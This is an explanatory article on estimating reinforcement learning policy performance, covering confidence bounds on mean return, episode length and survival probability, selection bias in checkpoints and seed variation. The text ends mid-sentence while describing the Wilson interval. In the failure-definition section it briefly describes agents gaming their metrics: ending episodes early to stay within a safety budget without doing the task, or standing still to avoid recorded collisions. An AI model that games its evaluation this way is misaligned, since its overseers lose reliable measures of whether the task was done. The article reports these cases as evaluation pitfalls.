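# Estimating how well a reinforcement learning policy performs: confidence bounds on mean reward, episode length and survival probability

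## What is being estimated when a trained policy is evaluated?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a real warehouse. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the program receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and an agent is a policy in operation. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the reward. After training, the policy stays fixed, and anyone who wants to use it needs to know how well it performs.

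An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state until the run ends or reaches a time limit. A rollout is the record of one episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming interface that much research code shares. It distinguishes termination, when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, such as a crash or a finish line, from truncation, when time runs out. The horizon, written H, is the maximum number of steps allowed in an episode.

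Suppose a simulated robot has to walk. It earns one point of reward for each time step it completes upright, a fall ends the episode, and the horizon is 1,000 steps. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard benchmark, is similar. Its two-legged robot also earns a point for every step on which it stays up, and its episodes also stop at 1,000 steps, but the reward also includes a bonus for moving forward and a small penalty for the torque the robot applies. Each time step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a full episode covers eight seconds of walking.

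### Why the same policy gives different episodes

Run the robot twice with the same policy, and it may fall after 212 steps the first time and not at all the second. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ, the sequence of states s and actions a, as a product. Leaving out the rewards, which can be random too, it is

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

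Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and π is the policy, which may itself pick actions at random. The last factor describes the environment's response, which may vary even when the state and action are the same. Training fixes only π. Any one source of randomness alone can make outcomes vary. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) ran fixed policies on simulated robots with deterministic physics. Only the starting state varied, yet each policy's total cost differed from run to run.

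Three numbers describe how an episode went:

- The return G is the sum of the rewards, $G=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}r_t$. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; γ = 1 means no discounting.
- The length L is the number of steps the episode lasts.
- The survival indicator S is 1 if the episode reaches the horizon, or its goal, without a failure, and 0 otherwise.

All three are random, and an evaluator tries to estimate their expected values: the mean reward E[G], the mean episode length E[L] and the survival probability Pr(S = 1). The survival probability is an expected value because the average of zeros and ones is the proportion of ones. Mean reward here is the mean reward per episode, not per step.

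For the walking robot, let L be the number of steps it completes upright, excluding the step on which it falls. Without discounting, the return then equals L, and S = 1 exactly when L = 1,000. The same structure appears in the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, where a cart balances a pole and earns one point per upright step for up to 1,000 steps.

Even here, mean length does not determine the survival probability. A robot with a mean length of 990 might complete 99% of its episodes and fall on the first step in the rest, or it might fall after exactly 990 steps every time, in which case its survival probability is zero. Any survival probability from 0 to 0.99 is compatible with that mean. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) makes the general point that infinitely many distributions of return, some tight and some very spread out, share the same expected value.

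If the robot also loses up to half a point per upright step for the energy it uses, return no longer depends only on episode length. A robot that loses 0.2 points per step and never falls ends with a return of 800. One that loses 0.05 points per step and always falls after 850 steps ends with 807.5, a higher return despite the fall. Published benchmarks mostly have mixed rewards of this kind, so mean return and mean length can't be calculated from each other. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, evaluates a policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with rewards for movement and posture and penalties for torque and hard contact. The policy's mean return was 1,017 with a standard deviation of 497, and its mean episode length was 780 steps with a standard deviation of 326.

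Discounting has a similar effect that is easier to miss. With γ = 0.99 and no energy penalty, a robot that falls after 500 steps has a return of 99.3, and one that never falls has 100.0, so late falls barely affect the score. Gros and colleagues' results for a simulated humanoid fit this pattern, with a standard deviation of 19% of the mean for undiscounted return and only 2% for return discounted at 0.99. Many algorithms discount during training for technical reasons. Where the task itself has no discount, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends treating the training discount as part of the agent and reporting the undiscounted return.

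### Survival until when, and without what?

A survival probability is defined only for a given horizon and definition of failure. If a robot has a one in a thousand chance of falling at each step, regardless of what came before, it survives 100 steps with probability 0.90, 1,000 steps with probability 0.37 and 10,000 steps with probability about 0.00005. In practice, horizons are conventions that differ between tasks. In its tests of robot policies, *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) allows 300 steps for grabbing a roller and 600 for placing cans in a box. The probability of walking upright for eight seconds in simulation is a reasonable thing to estimate, but most people would take "the robot doesn't fall over" to mean much more than that.

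Failure is also defined by convention. In *Walker2D*, the robot counts as healthy while its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and leans by no more than one radian (about 57 degrees), so a robot leaning at 50 degrees can still count as healthy.

Whether a policy appears reliable can depend on what counts as failure. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 episodes of a policy for a four-legged robot that had to complete a task while keeping a running safety cost within a budget. The policy failed in 1.5% of episodes when only failure at the task counted, and in 99.8% when only a breach of the safety budget counted. They argue for counting either event as a failure, because otherwise an agent can stay within the budget by ending episodes early without completing the task.

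An agent can also avoid recorded failures by standing still. Gros and colleagues evaluated a policy that had to cross a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. Its estimated collision probability was zero to two decimal places, but it reached the goal in only 49% of episodes because it often stayed put until the step limit. Its survival probability is close to 1 if only collisions count as failures, but about one half if missing the goal counts too. Either definition is valid, but the evaluator has to choose one before looking at the results, because choosing a definition to suit the data voids the statistical guarantee.

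### One policy, or the algorithm that produced it

Training is also random, because the policy's neural network usually starts from random weights and the experience it learns from depends on chance. So the same algorithm, run twice with different seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator), produces two different policies. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual rat in a maze and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat. The performance of one policy is $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid\pi]$, an average over episodes, and the performance of the algorithm is the average of $J(\pi)$ over all the policies it might produce.

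That second average may not describe any individual policy. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a task in which a car has to get up a hill. The mean final return was about −425, but the most common return was around −450, and a minority of agents scored around −250. Similarly, if nine in ten training runs of the walking robot yield a policy with survival probability 0.99 and the tenth yields one with 0.20, the algorithm's average survival probability is 0.911. None of the robots has that survival probability, so the average is of little use to someone who owns a robot with the worse policy.

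The two questions also need different data. Someone about to deploy a robot needs J(π) for the policy on board, but choosing a training method requires many training runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas et al., 2019) models an algorithm's performance as a random variable, and each training run supplies one observation of it. Running more episodes of the same policy does not add observations. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm in each environment, with one seed, and ran 10,000 episodes of each policy under each test condition. Their results are therefore precise estimates for those policies but provide very little information about the algorithms that trained them.

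### What a confidence bound asserts

Statistical model checking estimates such quantities from simulated runs, with a stated guarantee on the error. It comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove systems correct. Conventional probabilistic model checkers explore all the states a system can reach, which is infeasible when there are too many, so statistical model checkers sample random runs instead. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, observe that every property of interest is the expected value of some number computed from a run, so the same method works for returns, lengths and survival. The method is easy to carry out with a horizon, because H steps are always enough to determine that number. Without a horizon, the simulator needs some way to recognise that a robot still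 upright will never fall.

The evaluator runs $n$ episodes, records one number $X_i$ from each, and uses the sample mean, $\bar X=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i$, as the estimate. The guarantees require the episodes to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no episode influences another and all follow the same probability distribution. GS and colleagues therefore draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. The condition is easy to break. A physical robot's battery drains from one trial to the next. An evaluator who runs many simulators in parallel and keeps the first hundred episodes to finish will collect too many short ones, which for the walking robot means too many falls. Steps within an episode are far from independent, so a rollout of 1,000 steps counts as only one observation of the return.

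The sample mean will almost never equal the true mean μ exactly, so the evaluator needs a margin. A one-sided lower confidence bound is a number $\ell$, computed from the data, that satisfies

$$\Pr(\ell\le\mu)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where δ is the permitted error rate and 1 − δ the confidence level. The probability refers to the data, and hence to $\ell$; μ is a fixed number that nobody knows. For survival the lower bound is usually the one that matters, since the worry is that the robot is worse than it looked. A two-sided interval $[\ell,u]$ has to contain μ with probability at least 1 − δ, and the usual way to build one is to combine a lower and an upper bound, each with error rate δ/2.

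Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value when someone repeats the whole procedure many times, collecting new episodes each time. Vincent and colleagues computed their bounds 1,000 times in simulation, with δ set to 0.2 and a new batch of 100 rollouts each time. Some of their upper bounds on the Ant robot's failure probability fell below the true value, but no more than the one in five that δ allows.

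A method is sound if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every distribution it is meant for, at any sample size. Many popular methods are not sound. Budde and colleagues list several methods for probabilities, including the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, that reach the stated level only on average over all possible values of the true probability. For a particular policy, coverage can be much lower. If a robot's true survival probability is 0.999, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no falls. The textbook formula calculates its margin from the observed spread, which is zero in those batches, so the interval contains only the number 1. A nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true value about 90% of the time.

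Suppose a sound method gives the walking robot a 95% lower bound of 0.97 on survival probability. The 95% means that the method, used repeatedly on fresh data, produces a false bound at most one time in twenty. It is neither the robot's reliability, which the 0.97 concerns, nor the probability that this robot's survival probability exceeds 0.97, given the falls the evaluator saw. Calculating that second probability requires a Bayesian method and a prior distribution, which is an assumption made before the test about which survival probabilities are plausible. The bound also holds only for this policy, over 1,000 steps, with this definition of a fall and under the conditions that produced the episodes.

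A 95% confidence interval for a mean describes uncertainty about the mean, though people also misread it as the range that will contain 95% of episodes. Patterson and colleagues distinguish it from a tolerance interval, which describes the spread of individual outcomes and settles at a fixed width as data accumulate, whereas the confidence interval keeps shrinking. After a million episodes, an evaluator may know the robot's mean episode length to within a step or two, but the next episode can still end in a fall at step 40.

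## Why is one rollout, or a training curve, not enough?

Suppose an evaluator watches the walking robot once, and it completes all 1,000 steps. This result is only 1.1 times as likely under a policy with survival probability 0.99 as under one with survival probability 0.90, so an evaluator who thought the two equally plausible beforehand should now favor the better policy by odds of only 11 to 10. A fall would be much stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely under the worse policy, but even that policy falls in only 10% of rollouts.

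If a policy survives its only rollout, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its survival probability is at least 0.05. Any higher bound would be wrong more than 5% of the time for some policies. For example, an evaluator who claimed at least 0.5 after every success would be wrong 40% of the time about a policy that survives 40% of its episodes.

### A thousand steps are still one episode

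The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps of the rollout, but counting those steps separately does not improve the bound on its probability of surviving a full rollout. This holds even under the very favourable assumption that every step carries the same chance of a fall, regardless of what came before. A thousand upright steps then give a 95% upper bound of about 0.003 on that chance. A robot that falls with probability 0.003 at each step survives 1,000 steps with probability $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$, which is the lower bound the evaluator already had from counting the rollout as one success.

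Treating each step's reward as an independent observation makes the error in the average look smaller than it is. The robot's speed and balance carry over from one step to the next, so neighbouring rewards tend to be similar. If the correlation between rewards k steps apart is $\rho^k$, then n steps contain roughly as much information about the average reward per step as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent steps would. For ρ = 0.99, a rollout of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about five independent steps. Some conditions don't vary within an episode. If the simulator sets the floor's slipperiness at the start, a rollout on a dry floor doesn't show how the policy performs on a wet one, however long it runs.

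The same problem arises on a larger scale in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks in which robots do one job after another without a reset. Because each job starts in the state the previous one left, the paper warns that treating jobs as independent would underestimate the uncertainty. It recommends counting whole runs or accounting for the dependence explicitly.

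One run can be enough when it repeats the measurement many times independently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning for language models, defends using a single seed to measure a technique for speeding up text generation, because the run covered a whole set of prompts and results varied little from prompt to prompt. It does not extend the argument to training gains or claims about stability.

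### How the error shrinks with more episodes

When n episodes are independent and their returns have standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the sample mean, which statisticians call the standard error, is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Gros and colleagues' Ant policy had an average return of 1,017, with a standard deviation of 497. The standard error of the estimated mean is therefore 497 for one episode, about 50 for 100 episodes and about 5 for 10,000, so making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many episodes. The width of their published interval, 1,010 to 1,025, corresponds to about 17,000 episodes.

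A single episode also gives no estimate of σ, because the formula for the sample standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero when n = 1. Someone who sees one return of 1,017 can't tell whether the next will be 1,016 or 200.

More episodes help only if they differ. An evaluation script that restores the same seed before every episode may repeat one episode a hundred times. If nothing else varies, the returns are identical and the textbook confidence interval has zero width, as it does for a batch without falls. *GzDRL* (2026) shows the same effect in training. Five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed all ended with a return of 18.43 and identical policy parameters. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The same-seed runs were meant to show that results are reproducible, so zero variation was the right outcome. An evaluator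 can make results reproducible without repeating the same episode by fixing a list of different seeds in advance.

### Training curves against separate evaluation

Training a policy produces thousands of episodes, which can be used to assess it without running more. A training curve plots the average return of recent training episodes against the number of training steps. Gros and colleagues observe that even the papers that introduced DQN, PPO and SAC, three widely used algorithms, typically assessed agents only through such curves. Gros and colleagues therefore compared training curves with direct measurements of performance.

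They trained each policy in the usual way, but after every learning step they also ran extra episodes with exploration switched off and used these only for measurement. They ran single-seed experiments with PPO on Racetrack, a simplified driving task, and MinigridSafe, where an agent moves around a grid. They also ran ten-seed experiments on both tasks and on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using SAC for Half Cheetah. For the ten-seed experiments, they plotted one evaluation curve for the average over all seeds and another for the best seed.

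The training and evaluation curves mostly lay outside each other's 95% confidence intervals. Some mismatch is expected, because a curve averaged over ten seeds need not match the best seed. But the training curve also didn't match the evaluation average over the same ten seeds, which is the fairer comparison. Plotting the minimum and maximum across seeds, as some papers do, didn't help either.

In both single-seed experiments, the training curve also peaked at a clearly different point from the evaluation curve. Picking the policy at the training curve's peak would have given a substantially worse policy than the best one from the same run.

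Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the training curve is sometimes adequate. They searched for such cases and found some in which the training and evaluation curves nearly coincided, or in which the policy at the training peak was about as good as the best one. They call these cases rare but give no count, and three environments are too few to establish how common the problem is. They also acknowledge that evaluating after every learning step takes a lot of computation and may be impractical. But their experiments show that the discrepancy can be large, and a developer can't tell from the training curve alone whether it is.

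They attribute the gap to exploration, small samples and changes in the policy during sampling. Exploration means that the learning algorithm adds random actions, since otherwise it might never discover better ones. Suppose the walking robot would never fall without these random actions, but they cause a fall with probability one in a thousand at each step. Only 37% of training episodes then reach the horizon, although the finished policy's survival probability is 1.

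The policy also changes during training, so a sliding average over the last 100 episodes mixes results from policies of different ages. If the true mean return rose steadily from 400 to 600 over those episodes, the average would be about 500 when the current policy's mean return is 600. After a sudden collapse, the average stays too high until the good episodes have left the window. A shorter window reduces this lag but contains fewer episodes, so the average becomes noisier. The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for the lag, because its formula treats all the episodes in the window as coming from one distribution.

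Exploration usually makes the training curve too low, but other effects can make it too high. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which estimates from training data were more optimistic than those from separate validation. This can happen when a policy has adapted to the situations it trained on. There is no standard correction for these biases.

### The score that won

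Developers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Performance can fall during training, so the last checkpoint may not be the best, though *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* notes that many implementations return it. Evaluating every checkpoint and keeping the one with the highest score is a reasonable way to choose, but reporting that score as the policy's performance is a problem.

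Suppose ten checkpoints of the walking robot all have a survival probability of exactly 0.90, and an evaluator runs 20 episodes of each. The probability that at least one of them survives all 20 is

$$1-\left(1-0.9^{20}\right)^{10}\approx 0.73,$$

and the highest of the ten scores is 98.6% on average. The evaluator picks a winner, reports a survival rate of nearly 99% and deploys a robot that falls in one episode out of ten. If the evaluator runs 200 fresh episodes of the chosen checkpoint, the expected result is 90%, because those episodes played no part in the choice.

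Returns behave the same way. When the sample means are roughly normal, the highest sample mean among ten equally good checkpoints exceeds the true mean by 1.54 standard errors on average, and the highest among 100 exceeds it by 2.51. With the Ant's standard deviation and 100 episodes per checkpoint, these biases are about 77 and 125 points. The bias shrinks with more episodes per checkpoint. It also shrinks when one checkpoint is far better than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which one is selected. Training ten policies with different seeds and reporting the best score introduces the same bias.

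A lower confidence bound also loses its guarantee when it is selected for being the highest of several. If each of ten independent 95% lower bounds has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 40%, and choosing the highest bound favours the false ones. Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh episodes restores the guarantee, because the policy is then fixed before the data are collected. If running fresh episodes isn't feasible, each of the ten bounds can be computed at error rate δ/10. All ten then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chosen policy's bound holds with at least that probability too, but every bound is looser.

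Gros and colleagues' result on timing may be slightly exaggerated for the same reason. The peak of their evaluation curve is the highest of many noisy averages, so part of its advantage over the policy at the training peak may be luck.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes an automated search that uses a language model to write reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each task. When nine winners were evaluated again, seven scored lower than before, by at most 0.071 on the search's own scale, and two scored higher. Lower scores are expected because the winners were chosen for their high scores, but if drops and rises were equally likely, at least seven of nine would still drop about 9% of the time.

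The rule for selecting a checkpoint can matter as much as the differences that papers report. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares reinforcement learning methods for training language models on mathematics and code, and scores the same training runs under several selection rules. Taking the best checkpoint for each benchmark, rather than one at a fixed point in training, raised the average score by 1.98 points for the baseline methods and by 1.71 for the new ones. Part of that gain may be real, since the peak checkpoint may well be better. But several pairs of methods that were less than a point apart swapped order when the rule changed, and most papers in this area don't specify which rule they used.

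*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates real gains from luck by splitting the test items into two halves, choosing a checkpoint using one half, and scoring it on both. If the checkpoint's gain is larger on the half used to choose it, the excess is selection bias. The study concerns language models trained on examples, but the method works equally well with episodes. The simplest protocol is to select each checkpoint on validation tasks and reserve the benchmark for the final report, as *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does when training agents to operate a computer's command line.

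### Variation between training seeds

A claim about a training algorithm must also account for differences between the policies that different seeds produce. Henderson, Islam and colleagues did much to draw the field's attention to this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on Half Cheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves were far apart, and a t-test for a difference in means gave a p-value of 0.0016 averaged over the curve. Since both groups used the same algorithm, this was a false positive. A researcher comparing a new method with an old one could have published such a difference as an improvement. Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that selected the top few runs from a larger number or averaged fewer than five.

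Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, objected to the usual way of tuning an algorithm, in which researchers try many settings, keep the best and run those again with new seeds. The new runs give a fair estimate for the chosen settings, but the confidence interval ignores the possibility that a second round of tuning might have chosen different ones. In the extreme case, a researcher could count every parameter of the policy as a setting, learn the policy entirely through tuning and obtain an apparently perfect algorithm. Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times each on 15 simple environments, and recommended between 1,000 and 10,000 runs for comparisons of that kind.

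Few researchers have enough compute for many training runs on larger tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) traces the habit of using only a few runs to the rise of benchmarks that require a lot of compute, beginning with Atari video games. It finds that most published comparisons gave a single mean or median score and ignored the uncertainty from using a finite number of training runs. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and averages less sensitive to extreme runs.

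More recent experiments show how much runs can vary. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and recorded each run's average return over all of training. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. The mean curve matched no individual run, and a band of one standard deviation around it excluded all the failed runs, as did the even narrower standard error band.

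Small numbers of seeds can also agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, the 95% interval for an algorithm's final score extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two of its eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to be similar. A few seeds can instead include an unusually high share of failures. In *RLDISCOVER*, each run on the hill-climbing car task either solved it, with a return of around −130, or failed with exactly −200. Three seeds happened to include two failures and gave a mean of −178.6, but the mean over ten seeds was −144.9.

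Extra evaluation can't remove this variation. If an evaluator scores each trained policy m times and averages the scores, the variance of the result across training runs is

$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{m},$$

and only the evaluation term shrinks as m grows. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory in a grid world, estimates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three. Those two figures imply that about three quarters of the variance comes from training, and that even perfect evaluation would leave a need for more than 30 seeds. For someone with a single finished policy, the training term is irrelevant.

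### What papers report now

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Practice is mixed, and the most detailed recent surveys of it come from robotics, where each trial takes time and equipment. *PhAIL* (2026) examined 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on robots that follow instructions using cameras and language models. Most used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation usually have 10 to 60 trials, often with no information on whether the comparison is statistically valid. Many of these policies learned by imitating people rather than from rewards, but an evaluator needs the same number of trials either way.

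Large test programmes don't necessarily measure uncertainty better. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one benchmark that covers hundreds of test sets with a single training seed and a single evaluation seed per method, and another that ran thousands of rollouts at seven institutions without publishing confidence intervals. It also describes a more careful team that ran 50 trials per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, and warned that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, cites an audit of a popular robot benchmark that found many reported improvements were not statistically significant. It adds that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share an operator or a physical setup, in which case the evidence is weaker than the number of trials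 suggests.

Some papers do report how imprecise their estimates are. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task and gives a 95% margin of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. For a success rate near 90%, it gives a margin of ±19 points, so the interval extends to 109%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the margin near 50% to about ±10 points.

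## How is the probability of avoiding failure bounded?

Survival is the simplest of the three quantities to bound, because each episode gives only a yes or a no. The evaluator fixes the horizon and the definition of failure, runs n independent episodes and counts the failures. If an episode fails with probability p, the number of failures K follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

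The survival probability is 1 − p, so an upper bound of 0.03 on p gives a lower bound of 0.97 on survival.

The number of failures is still binomial when some starting positions are harder than others, as long as the simulator draws a new starting position for every episode. For example, if half of the walking robot's starting positions are harmless and the other half lead to a fall 2% of the time, each episode fails with probability 1%.

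Since p is the only unknown, one can calculate a method's exact coverage without simulation. There are only n + 1 possible counts, and each produces an interval. The coverage at a given p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. Budde and colleagues compare methods in this way.

### The textbook interval near 0 and 1

The interval in most introductory textbooks is the Wald interval. With $\hat p=k/n$ as the observed failure rate, it is

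$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where z comes from the normal distribution and equals 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on two approximations: that the observed rate is normally distributed around p, and that the observed rate can stand in for p in the formula for the spread. Both are poor when failures are rare. One fall in 100 episodes gives an interval from −0.0095 to 0.0295, which includes impossible negative probabilities. No falls at all give an interval of zero width.

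Gros and colleagues report such intervals for two policies. The collision probability is [0.0; 0.0] for the grid-crossing policy that often stood still, and the probability that another policy gets a car to the top of a hill is [1.0; 1.0]. Their software recorded both estimates as precise enough after 1,000 episodes, although 1,000 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of about 0.003. Stopping the grid evaluation at that point would have produced the same printed interval from far less evidence. This did little harm because another quantity took longer to estimate, so the evaluation continued to about 249,000 episodes, after which a sound upper bound would also round to zero.

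The Wald interval is still inaccurate when a few failures are observed. Gros and colleagues' simulated running robot ended about 0.9% of its episodes with a negative return, and they give a Wald interval of 0.0049 to 0.0131. The width implies about 2,000 episodes, of which about 18 had negative returns. A sound 95% interval for those numbers runs from 0.0053 to 0.0142. The Wald interval is too low at both ends, so it makes the policy look slightly safer than the data justify.

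The Wald interval's coverage is too low even when averaged over all values of p. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on measuring how many relevant documents a search finds, reports that a nominal 95% Wald interval has a mean coverage of 85.1% with 20 observations, and that its coverage drops close to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

### Which failure probabilities are still plausible?

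The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, bounds p without using the normal approximation. It rules out every value of p that would make the observed number of failures implausibly small.

Suppose the walking robot falls twice in 100 episodes. If its failure probability were 10%, it would fall at most twice in only 0.2% of such batches, so 10% is implausible. At 5%, this would happen in 12% of batches, so 5% is still plausible. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0616, the value at which two or fewer falls would occur 5% of the time. The lower bound on survival is therefore 0.938, although the robot survived 98% of its episodes. A one-sided Wald bound would have been 0.957.

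In general, after k failures in n episodes (with k < n), the upper bound U is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The bound is wrong only if U falls below the true failure probability p. This happens only when the observed number of failures is so low that a policy with failure probability p would produce that many or fewer less than a fraction δ of the time. The bound is therefore wrong with probability less than δ. This argument uses no approximation and holds for every p and every n.

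Nobody needs to solve the equation by trial and error, because the answer is a quantile of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters. To see the connection, imagine that each episode draws a random number evenly between 0 and 1 and fails if the number is below p. At most k episodes fail exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest of the n numbers is at least p, and that number follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Writing B(q; a, b) for the value below which a beta variable with parameters a and b falls with probability q, the one-sided upper bound is

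$$U=B(1-\delta;\;k+1,\;n-k),$$

which is the form that GS and colleagues use. A two-sided interval gives half the error rate to each end:

$$\left[\,B(\delta/2;\;k,\;n-k+1),\;\;B(1-\delta/2;\;k+1,\;n-k)\,\right].$$

The lower end is 0 when there are no failures, and the upper end is 1 when every episode fails.

Statisticians often call this the exact interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the coverage is usually above the stated level. This happens because K can only be a whole number. With 100 episodes, the lowest possible 95% upper bound is 0.0295, which results when no episode fails. The bound therefore can't be wrong if the true failure probability is 0.01. If it is 0.03, the bound is wrong whenever no episode fails, which happens 4.8% of the time. The error rate is at most the stated 5%,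 and it is zero for the safest policies. Other sound methods, such as those of Blyth, Still and Casella and of Wang, give somewhat shorter intervals, but Budde and colleagues say they are intricate to program and require a great deal of computation.

GS and colleagues accept a policy only if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. They rejected a policy that steers a simulated car to a goal because its upper bound was 5.10%, although it failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes. They wanted all their bounds for a policy, across nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, to hold simultaneously with 90% confidence, so they gave each bound a ninth of the permitted 10% probability of error. If they had tested only the noise-free condition, the 90% bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

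### When no episode fails

The case that matters most for safe policies is also the easiest to calculate. If the failure probability is p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for k = 0:

$$U=1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln\delta}{n}.$$

For δ = 0.05, −ln δ is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred episodes without a failure give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure probability, and 1,000 give about 0.3%. For n = 1, the exact formula gives 0.95, which matches the lower bound of 0.05 on survival after a single successful rollout. A two-sided 95% interval allows only half the error rate at the upper end, so the bound becomes about 3.7/n.

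In GS and colleagues' results, a policy for a four-legged robot never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes, and they report a bound of 0.0004. The division by nine makes the error rate δ for that bound about 0.011, so −ln δ is 4.5.

Turning the formula round gives the number of failure-free episodes that an evaluator needs in order to show that p is no higher than a target:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

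| Failure probability to be shown | Clean episodes, 95% confidence | Clean episodes, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 299 | 459 |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| at most 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making the target failure probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many episodes, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 54% more. For targets much below 0.01%, running the policy and waiting for failures soon becomes impractical.

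These numbers of episodes are enough only if no episode ends in failure, and a policy that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail at least once. A robot with a failure probability of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a fall. A robot with half that failure probability has a 22% chance. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot needs a failure probability of about 0.0035%, which is 28 times lower than the 0.1% limit the test is meant to support.

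An evaluator can make the test less strict by allowing some failures. With one permitted failure, showing a failure probability of at most 0.1% takes about 4,740 episodes. The evaluator has to choose the number of episodes and permitted failures beforehand, because adding episodes after seeing a fall changes the error rate. If the evaluator planned 299 episodes and the robot falls once, the upper bound is still valid, but it is about 1.6% instead of the 1% it would have been with no falls.

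### Okamoto's bound and the Wilson interval

Okamoto's bound, from 1959, is simpler than Clopper–Pearson and also sound. It states that

$$\Pr(\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

and the same inequality holds in the other direction. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a one-sided margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, and sharing δ between the two ends gives $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. It is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity with a known range, and many authors use Hoeffding's name for both.

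The margin depends only on n and δ, so it is no narrower when failures are rare. It has to be wide enough for p = one half, where a yes-or-no outcome is most variable. After 1,000 clean episodes, the one-sided Okamoto bound is 0.039, thirteen times the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.003. Showing a failure probability of at most 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean episodes with Okamoto's bound, compared with 2,995 with Clopper–Pearson. Budde and colleagues calculate that with 50 episodes and a nominal 90% level, the coverage is above 98% for every p. They advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities at all.

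The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but drops the other one. It contains every p that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

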